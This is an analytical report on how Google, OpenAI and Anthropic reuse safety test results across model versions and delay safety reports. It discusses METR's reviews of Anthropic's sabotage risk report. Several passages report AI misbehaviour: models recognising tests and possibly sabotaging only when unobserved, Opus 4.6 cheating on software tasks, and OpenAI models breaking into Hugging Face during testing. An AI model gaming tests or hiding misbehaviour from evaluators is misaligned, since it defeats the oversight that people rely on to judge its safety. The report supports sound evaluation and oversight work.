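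The March model had stayed below the thresholds for weapons, AI research and deception, so Google did not repeat those tests. It had reached the threshold for one hacking risk, "Cyber Uplift Level 1", but not the critical level itself. A model at the critical level could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less of the cost with 2024 AI tools. Google thought a revision might reach that level in the next few months, so it could not assume that the May version was safe.

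On the repeated hacking tests, the May version solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March model. Google concluded that the May version was still below the critical level.

### Is the continuity assumption sound?

Most updates are small, and carrying over test results from earlier models leaves a company more time for new tests and for the models that change most. Frequent releases are not a problem in themselves. Google can release three Flash models in six weeks without weakening the assumption that earlier results still apply, as long as the three together improve no more than one model would have in the same period.

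The early evidence also favours Google. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had led it to expect that 2.5 would not reach any critical level, and its tests of the March version of 2.5 confirmed this. The March and May versions had similar scores on most general benchmarks, so Google could see that the two were closely related without repeating every test.

But the hacking alert shows that the gap can shrink quickly. Gemini 2.0 was presumably below the alert threshold, and the next generation was above it. The May card gives neither the size of the gap nor the time between regular tests, so outsiders cannot check whether g is smaller than C − A and have to trust Google's judgement.

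In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) discusses the more general question of "projectibility", which is whether a result from tested cases supports a claim about untested ones. Reynolds argues that "product names and version families don't establish continuity", so a result for one version does not automatically apply to a later one. The evaluator needs either evidence from the later version or a rule announced beforehand about when to test again.

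Google has a rule about the next test, so its argument is stronger than one that relies only on the Gemini 2.5 name. But the rule provides no new evidence about the versions released before that test. In Reynolds's hypothetical example of a legal research assistant, claims about a later version of the software are "unresolved", meaning neither supported nor defeated. The same label seems to fit the three fields marked "N/A" for the May version. Google went further and called the version "unlikely" to reach a critical level. That claim may well be true, but it depends on the undisclosed gap.

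AI research is the most doubtful of the three. Google reported that the May version was significantly better at code. It rose from 70.4% to 75.6% on one coding benchmark, though it did slightly worse on another, which tests whether a model can fix real software. Google's test of AI research consists largely of programming tasks, so a coding improvement is a good reason to repeat it. The card is also unclear about how close the March model had come. Google gives that model's average score as 0.73 relative to a good human-written solution, but elsewhere puts its average performance at roughly 10–30% of a human expert's. Google recalculated the first figure for the May card and may have forgotten to update the second.

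Similar totals can also hide changes in individual results. In an experiment Reynolds describes, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median net change in scores was less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven. In Google's hacking tests, the May version solved one fewer easy challenge than the March model and two more medium ones. The card does not list which challenges each version solved, so the two may differ more than their totals suggest.

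Later models have so far supported Google's conclusion on hacking. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, Google reported that it ran more hacking tests because Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. According to the passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than 3 Pro but still below the critical level. In August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash was also below it. This is encouraging because that result came more than a year after the first alert. However, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists two new versions of the framework in that time, so the critical level may have changed.

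By then Google was also using a different argument for carry-over. It applied the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, although 3.7 had reached alert thresholds, because it saw no meaningful new abilities in the newer model. This argument compares two existing models, so Google doesn't have to guess how fast future models will improve. But if Google compares each version only with the one before, many small gains could add up to a large one that no single comparison reveals. A full test at regular intervals keeps such a gain from going unnoticed, provided Google sticks to the schedule.

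### Gemini 2.0 Pro, "an experimental model only"

Gemini 2.0 Pro never lost its experimental label, although 2.5 Pro eventually did. Google DeepMind's index of model cards includes Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but not 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, Google released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only".

Google did test 2.0 Pro, and it published some of the results in the May 2025 card for its successor, 2.5 Pro. It reported that both models had improved on the medium hacking challenges but failed most of the hard ones. It also noted that users could already get much of 2.5's weapons-related information from Gemini 2.0. It did not compare the two models on deception because it had changed those tests too much since evaluating 2.0 Pro.

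These results appeared as background to an assessment of 2.5 Pro, after it had replaced 2.0 Pro. They are no substitute for a model card, which would have set out 2.0 Pro's own limitations and safety results. Google had relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0 when it judged that 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous, but without a card for 2.0 Pro, outsiders had little chance to examine that part of the evidence when 2.5 came out.

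Google does not seem to have promised a card for 2.0 Pro, but the omission shows how a company can avoid a report without breaking a promise. If a report is due only when a model leaves its experimental stage, and a newer model replaces it before then, the report never becomes due. Google had tied its technical report on the 2.5 family to general release in the same way. If a new family had replaced 2.5 in May, Google could have skipped that report too.

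2.5 Pro was clearly available to more than a few testers, which makes the label a weaker excuse. Under the definition that the British lawmakers proposed, the model's release on 25 March would count as deployment, whatever Google called it.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

Since then, Google has usually published its safety documents at or close to release. For Gemini 3 Pro, it published a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities in November 2025, the month the model came out. Google DeepMind's index dates the card 18 November, but the report gives only the month, so it is unclear whether the two appeared together. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes more essential information than earlier cards. The index dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card 19 February 2026, the day that model came out.

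Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two steps. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that a small group of cybersecurity partners got the model on 30 September 2026. General release followed on 13 October, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The index lists the same date for the model card, and Dragan and Popa (2026) published a post on the model's safety that day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

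Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* is dated October 2026, with no day given. It has more than 90 pages, including sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Google's first model card for 2.5 Pro, by comparison, did not mention outside testers.

By the lawmakers' definition, Argon's card was on time, because the public could not use the model until 13 October. The partners had the model for 13 days before the date the index gives for the card, although Google may have given them safety information privately. An earlier version of the card may also have existed, since the index shows only the latest update.

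On 10 November, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the next model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. A version of the index whose latest entry is dated 5 November has no card for Gemini 4 Carbon, but that version may predate the model.

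## OpenAI's Pro models: released without a safety report of their own

OpenAI sells some models in a "Pro" version that costs more, takes longer to answer and does better on hard tasks. It released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without publishing safety results for either. OpenAI applied a standard model's results to a more powerful version of the same model, unlike Google, which had applied an older Gemini version's results to a newer one.

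OpenAI omitted these evaluations but broke no promise, because it had not promised a separate report on either Pro version. Newer Pro versions replaced both within three months, and nobody seems to have tested the older ones properly since.

### How a Pro version works

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. Outsiders generally assume that a Pro version works through a question several times at once and selects the best attempt.

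This can make a big difference. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A system that always picked a correct attempt when there was one would therefore solve about 76% of these problems, with no change to the model's weights. Real gains are probably smaller, because the attempts tend to fail on the same problems and the system sometimes picks the wrong one.

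The GPT-5.5 card reports results from hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of the expert-level tasks in one attempt and 71.4% with five. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% in one attempt. Extra attempts therefore helped GPT-5.4 about as much as upgrading to GPT-5.5 did, although the margins of error were 16 to 20 points. The institute also counted a task as solved if any of the five attempts worked, while a Pro version has to choose one answer.

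### The "strong proxies" argument

| Pro version | Released | Published safety results for the Pro version |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 2025 | None; OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | Biological tests |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None found |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None found |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Some biological and hacking tests |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | Announced September 2026 | Unclear |

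When OpenAI released o3-pro, it said the full safety details were in the o3 card because o3-pro used the same underlying model. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that the Pro version was the standard reasoning model with extra parallel computation. It therefore considered the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro and did not repeat the tests.

OpenAI made an exception for biology and ran its biological tests on GPT-5 Pro too, because parallel computation could raise some scores and the standard model was already near the "High" threshold. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

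The exception suggests a sensible rule of retesting wherever extra computation might push a model over a threshold. Under that rule, OpenAI could defend skipping the tests of GPT-5.4 Pro because it already treated the standard GPT-5.4 as High in both biology and hacking and had applied the matching safeguards. A better score from Pro would have changed nothing unless it indicated the Critical level, so the retest would have been nearly moot from the start.

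This defence is weaker for GPT-5.2 Pro. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in hacking. OpenAI had therefore not put GPT-5.2 in that category, and the Pro version's extra computation could in principle have moved it there. This doesn't establish how close GPT-5.2 came to High, though OpenAI did treat a later coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, as High.

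### Should OpenAI test the model or the system?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected when o3-pro came out without its own system card. He argued that developers call these reports "system cards" because safety depends on more than the underlying model. He also said that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be similar, or because other launches were coming and the time was better spent elsewhere, it should have said so. Fast model replacement makes the second reason more tempting. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked simply to see o3-pro's scores on the same charts as other models' scores.

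A decent reply to this objection is that anyone with access to a standard model can ask it the same question many times and have another model choose the best answer. OpenAI therefore needs to make the standard model safe even when customers use it this way. If it has done that, its own Pro version shouldn't add much danger.

The reply works only if the tests of the standard model allowed for that much extra computation. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound and notes that longer runs or different surrounding software could reveal more capability. Customers also can't copy a Pro version exactly, because OpenAI doesn't show them the model's full reasoning. They can probably get fairly close, and comparing their version with the standard model would be a useful test.

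The "strong proxies" argument is more convincing for a model's behaviour than for its abilities. If the standard model reliably refuses to help with a crime, several parallel attempts will probably all refuse. But for a difficult laboratory problem, a single correct attempt may be enough. The argument could also fail for behaviour if, for example, the standard model occasionally gives a harmful answer and the selection process favours that answer as the most helpful one.

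### The $6,000 mistake

Two outside researchers, Parv Mahajan and Andy Wang, found the gap by accident. Their blog post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art), describes running LAB-Bench, a set of tests of biology research skills, during a safety study of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. They meant to include GPT-5.2 Thinking, the standard reasoning model, but ran GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake, at a cost of $6,000.

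GPT-5.2 Pro did noticeably better than expected. On Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench about interpreting scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 using tools. There were no published safety-relevant results to check this against, because GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card. GPT-5.4 Pro didn't have one either.

Mahajan and Wang estimated that for about two months, GPT-5.2 Pro was the best model in the world on at least some dual-use biology tasks (those with both beneficial and harmful applications). They counted from its release on 11 December 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, which is 56 days.

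This is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence. Fig-QA is the only biology score they report, and being good at reading figures falls far short of being able to help make a weapon. The end date is also uncertain. They describe Opus 4.6 as the first model that "seems to outclass" GPT-5.2 Pro, but the two scored about the same on Fig-QA.

Their case that GPT-5.4 Pro was the new leader also rested partly on a guess. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 83.3%, against 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Opus 4.6. But it was behind Gemini on one version of a broad academic exam, and they hadn't tested it in virology, where they expected it to lead. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests would still apply. They objected to the precedent and to researchers not knowing what the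 strongest available systems could do.

Readers soon pointed out that the problem was older than the post suggested, and Mahajan and Wang added a prominent correction. They acknowledged that Pro versions had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro and that other people had noticed. They also accepted that a Pro version is probably the standard model with extra machinery around it, and withdrew their claim that the safety community had largely ignored the issue. In the comments, one of them conceded that "SOTA system" would be more accurate than "SOTA model".

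They kept their recommendations, arguing that any harm would come from the whole system. OpenAI itself presents Pro as a distinct product, with a much higher price and a separate listing for developers. Mahajan and Wang want a team of one to three people to run a ready-made set of safety tests on any major model released without a substantive card. The main obstacle is money, as their own bill for a single benchmark shows.

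### An omitted test and a postponed one

OpenAI came closest to a commitment when it explained why it retested GPT-5 Pro in biology, but that explanation covered a single decision and did not set a policy for later models. OpenAI may also have tested GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro privately. Mahajan and Wang would bet "significant money" that GPT-5.4 Pro was not tested as thoroughly as the standard model before release, but outsiders cannot check whether they are right.

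There was no plan to follow up on the Pro versions, but the GPT-5.5 card does include a deferred evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. These differed slightly from the version OpenAI released, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences "as needed". If no further report appears, outsiders can't tell whether SecureBio found no important differences or never ran the tests.

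Evaluators had time to test GPT-5.2 Pro before its replacement came out. A four-week test begun on release day would have ended on 8 January 2026, four weeks before the release of Opus 4.6 and eight weeks before that of GPT-5.4 Pro. But GPT-5.4 Pro was already out when Mahajan and Wang published their post, and they understandably concentrated on it.

Apart from the accidental LAB-Bench run, neither OpenAI nor anyone else seems to have published safety tests of GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro. In its biochemistry results for GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI uses the standard GPT-5.4 as the baseline, so readers cannot see how much the Pro version improved from one generation to the next. A late test of GPT-5.4 Pro could still provide that comparison if OpenAI kept a working copy.

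### The results for GPT-5.5 Pro

Seven weeks after releasing GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI repeated in the GPT-5.5 card that the standard model's results are "generally" strong proxies for the Pro version's. It added that it tests the Pro version separately where the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

On the biochemistry test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The Pro setting added almost seven points, about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so someone who saw only the standard score would have thought that little had changed.

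OpenAI had decided beforehand to investigate further if a score rose by 30%, which it measured in percentage points. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 8.29 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, well below that threshold. Relative to GPT-5.4 Thinking's score, however, the gain was 27%, much closer to the threshold.

On a second test, about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, compared with an expert baseline of 80%. The standard GPT-5.5 fell below the baseline when OpenAI excluded refusals. The test has only 60 questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so Pro's lead over the experts amounts to one correct answer.

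The hacking results were less striking. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in web applications, both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro did slightly better than earlier models. OpenAI skipped another set of hacking challenges for Pro because the standard model had already scored close to the maximum. That is a good reason to skip a test, and OpenAI stated it in the card, as Brundage had asked it to do for o3-pro.

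None of these scores changed OpenAI's overall classification, because the company already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and hacking. In that sense, the standard model's results were good enough for choosing the Pro version's safeguards, even though they were a poor guide to its biochemistry score.

### GPT-6 Astra Pro

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that customers on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would also get GPT-6 Astra Pro. The Astra card's discussion of biological and hacking tests gives scores for Astra but no separate scores for Astra Pro, so it is unclear whether OpenAI tested the Pro version separately or again relied on tests of the standard model.

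This probably makes little difference for hacking, because OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, the highest level in its framework, and had tested it with a lot of computation. In one exercise, Astra could use up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task) to attack a web browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

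A separate test would be most useful in biology, because Astra was at the High level and could still move up. Astra came closest to OpenAI's provisional Critical threshold on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Extra parallel computation might not close that gap, but the GPT-5.5 Pro results are a good reason to check.

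OpenAI can add this kind of information after release, as it did on 29 September with an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots work more independently than a chatbot, so they may need extra scrutiny more than Astra Pro does. Still, OpenAI evidently accepts that a new system can need its own safety information even when the underlying model is the same.

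Testing every version would be harder now, because Pro is no longer the only option that uses more computation. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a "max" setting for longer reasoning and an "ultra" mode that uses subagents. A practical compromise would be for OpenAI to run the most important ability tests on whichever available setting scores highest and name that setting in the system card.

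## Claude Opus 4.6: outside reviews and the models that followed

Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Opus 4.6 when it released the model on 5 February 2026, and a promised report on sabotage risk five days later. Outside testers had only days with the model before release. The evaluation group METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments five weeks and three months after the release.

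By the time of the second review, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and begun sharing a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a limited group.

### Outside testing before release

According to Anthropic's system card, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when working inside an AI company, and found no instances of sabotage. It later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model.

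It also warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught. More testing time helps detect rare sabotage. If testers see none in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. But extra runs help little if the model sabotages only when it expects not to be caught, because a model that recognises a test may behave well in every run.

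The second problem kept Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, from giving a formal assessment. Apollo received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, 12 and 10 days before release. It saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's output often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo decided it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence either way.

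The British institute, by contrast, saw Opus 4.6 mention being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The two groups ran different tests, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Although Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, it was evidently better at recognising them. When the institute showed each model two conversations and asked which was the test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

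The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to study the model's hacking abilities. It found previously unknown weaknesses in real software and planned to report them to the software's maintainers.

Apollo said it would give no assessment "at this stage", and Anthropic said it was still interested in working with Apollo. It is unclear whether Apollo ever returned to Opus 4.6. If it did not, that was not a lapse, because Apollo had not promised to return and had explained its decision publicly. Readers of the system card could see which evidence was missing and why.

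### How the testing windows compare

The blogger miclchen used Opus 4.6 to help collect published testing times for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, then spot-checked the results. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
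| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures only partly support testers' complaint to Axios in July 2026 that testing time was shrinking. The British institute's time with Opus shrank from one version to the next, but METR had less than a week with o1-preview in 2024, so short windows are not new. Companies often publish no figure, and some of these figures measure how long testers had access to the model while others measure how long they spent testing it.

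Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5, about 15 business days, fell short of the 20 in the European Union's guideline. A longer window might have let Apollo build its experiments, though Apollo did not say how long it needed. An evaluator could also build such experiments between releases and reuse them if they still worked on the next model.

### The sabotage review

In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the company argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions was "very low but not negligible". The argument had four main parts:

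1. Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals.
2. Its tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. It would struggle to carry out ambitious harmful plans under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

METR began its review on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of the original and revised reports on 12 March, 35 days after the release of Opus 4.6 and 35 days before the release of Opus 4.7.

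In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall conclusion but was uncertain about the third part of the argument. It thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, and it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs of METR's software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had not tested the two models in exactly the same way.

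Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5, which had shown no warning signs in wide use. METR reviewed private information about how Anthropic trained the two models and thought the changes might be too large for the older model's behaviour to offer much assurance about the newer one. An outsider could not have raised this objection from the public report alone.

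METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". A late review can therefore draw on evidence from public use, but this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, and it is weak if the model hides its aims. Anthropic acknowledged that a model could in principle avoid noticeable misbehaviour for many months after release, though it considered this very unlikely at current levels of ability.

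The review came early enough to affect how Anthropic used its newest Opus model. METR recommended, for instance, that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all. This would protect against later models too. Anthropic had also described the conditions under which its conclusion would apply to similar future models. METR mostly agreed with them but wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with weaker safeguards.

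### The automated research review

The second review covered the risk that AI could automate research in a sensitive field, such as weapons or AI itself, and cause dangerously fast progress. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the limits of most of the relevant automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

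METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised that survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

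Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. During METR's second review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated the error in its first review, in March, by writing that all five changed their answers, and it corrected this in the second.

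METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it. If models ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this judgement largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any relevant field. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

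Public use is probably better evidence here than in the sabotage review. If a widely available model could do a research team's job, some of its users would probably notice and talk about it, whereas a model with hidden aims would have reason to avoid attention.

### What the second review could still change

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 | 0 |
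| 12 March | METR publishes its sabotage review | 35 |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the Mythos Preview system card | 61 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| 8 May | METR publishes its automated research review | 92 |

METR started the second review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent it supporting documents, and published the review nine weeks later. In a footnote, METR said the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models and "thus does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as its most capable model yet, with "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. The review presumably did not cover Opus 4.7 either, unless that model was no more capable than Opus 4.6.

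A finding of high risk would still have mattered, because Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 at the time and could have restricted it. But a company that wants to automate its own research will probably use its strongest model, so the reassuring conclusion about Opus 4.6 lost much of its practical value once Mythos Preview existed.

METR's criticism of the survey method stayed useful longer, because Anthropic could apply it to its next model. METR suggested surveying more people, wording the questions more neutrally and adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. If METR had shelved the review in April because Opus 4.7 was out, Anthropic could have reused the survey without hearing these objections.

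METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report's account of the missing answer. It promised another review only if Anthropic's changes materially affected its opinions. The lack of another review would therefore be as ambiguous as the lack of published results from SecureBio's planned retest of GPT-5.5.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the publication of either review, and outsiders might then never have seen its findings, though METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so a missing review would have raised questions. Anthropic vetoed neither. METR said the only redaction was to reword one minor issue in the first review to reveal less about how Anthropic trained its models.

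### Risk reports at regular intervals

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and committed to regular risk reports. It publishes a system card with each release, but it publishes risk reports every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. It must publish the next report even if it has replaced every model covered in the last one.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets these terms:

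- Each report has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication.
- It covers every publicly deployed model as of that date. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, in either automated research or high-stakes misalignment (harmful actions by the AI itself).
- Between reports, Anthropic will publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model with significantly greater risks of these two kinds, it has 30 days after reaching that judgement.

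A fixed interval makes even a short delay visible. Under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that it had finished one round three days late. Google's "coming soon" report, by contrast, had no deadline. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That may be right, but it also meant that more new models could come out between evaluations.

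Anthropic has published two of these regular reports, in February and August 2026, and a separate risk report on Mythos Preview. It published the August report on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap between those dates is 30 days, the maximum allowed.

### What the schedule can miss

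Consecutive reports can come out six months apart. If the first has a coverage date 30 days before its publication and the second has no such delay, the coverage dates can be about seven months apart. A model that Anthropic released and retired between those dates could miss both reports. This shouldn't happen to the recent Opus models, which Anthropic keeps available for at least a year, but it could happen to a short-lived preview.

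Mythos Preview shows how the exceptions can help. It had "strictly limited distribution" from early April until Anthropic updated it with Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A policy covering only public models might not have applied to it, but Anthropic gave it a separate risk report.

Regular reports can also come late for a model that stays on sale. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, nine days after the August report's coverage date, and replaced it with Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The next report is not due until 14 February 2027, almost seven months after Opus 5 was released and nearly five months after it was replaced. Users had the system card from release day, but they may have to wait until February for the fuller assessment.

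In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the month between coverage and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but "now it seems like quite a while". A shorter gap would make reports more current, but Anthropic would have to keep revising its analysis as new models arrived. It introduced the 30-day allowance in July to avoid those revisions.

Older models may also get little attention. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", and covers all other models in about a page. This is reasonable if the newest models pose the most risk, but someone still using Opus 4.6 will learn less about that model from this report than from the ones published in February.

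The exception for more capable models lets Anthropic decide what counts as "significantly" more capable. A series of small improvements might never trigger a separate analysis, although the next regular report should still cover their combined effect.

Outside reviews are less certain to happen than the reports themselves. The policy requires one only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report.

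METR reviewed part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto publication, though it made no redactions. The review came out on 20 October, 67 days after the report and four weeks after Opus 5.5. Regular reporting does not prevent late reviews, but it means a late review can still inform the next report.

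### Assessing companies instead of models

The August report also described a failure in how Anthropic operated its models, which tests of a single model would be unlikely to reveal. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off. Replacing one model with another would not necessarily have fixed this.

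Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change, in a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, to greater uncertainty after incidents during hacking tests. METR's sabotage review had relied partly on the absence of major incidents with Opus 4.6. The new rating shows why an assessment based on a few weeks without major incidents needs updating, though it does not show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6.

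METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, when Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's newest Opus model. A new release would not make such a study moot, since the company might still be using the same monitoring and security. But the findings also become outdated as a company gives its agents more work and more access, so METR would have to repeat the study regularly. Since the study, the four companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters.

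Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo, has argued that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Axios reported his comments in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing. If Hobbhahn is right, even a test that finishes on release day may be too late. Anthropic, for example, used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it.

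On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause gives testers more time with the models already on sale, but a duty triggered only by public release may not apply to the next models Anthropic builds. The company's next risk report is still due by mid-February and must cover any internal model that the company judges significantly riskier than earlier ones.

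## GPT-4o: one name for a changing model

Anthropic gave each new Opus model its own number, so METR could say which model each review covered, but OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for a series of models from May 2024 onwards. OpenAI published its GPT-4o safety report almost three months after launch, just after a second version appeared, and did not say which version it had tested.

A company can replace a model without changing the name, so outsiders may not notice that an old test result is out of date.

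### From launch to safety report

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it said only that the model posed no more than a medium risk in any category of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had made the same White House commitments as Google, and those commitments set no deadline for safety reports. Critics outside the company noticed that GPT-4o's safety report was missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. OpenAI rated the model low risk for hacking, biological threats and acting autonomously, and just above the threshold for medium risk for persuasion. METR also tested GPT-4o, but only after its release, and its *Evaluation reports* dates the result 7 August.

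| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launch; first snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |
| 6 August 2024 | Second snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 |
| 8 August 2024 | Safety report |
| 20 November 2024 | Third snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
| 24–25 April 2025 | Flattering update in ChatGPT |
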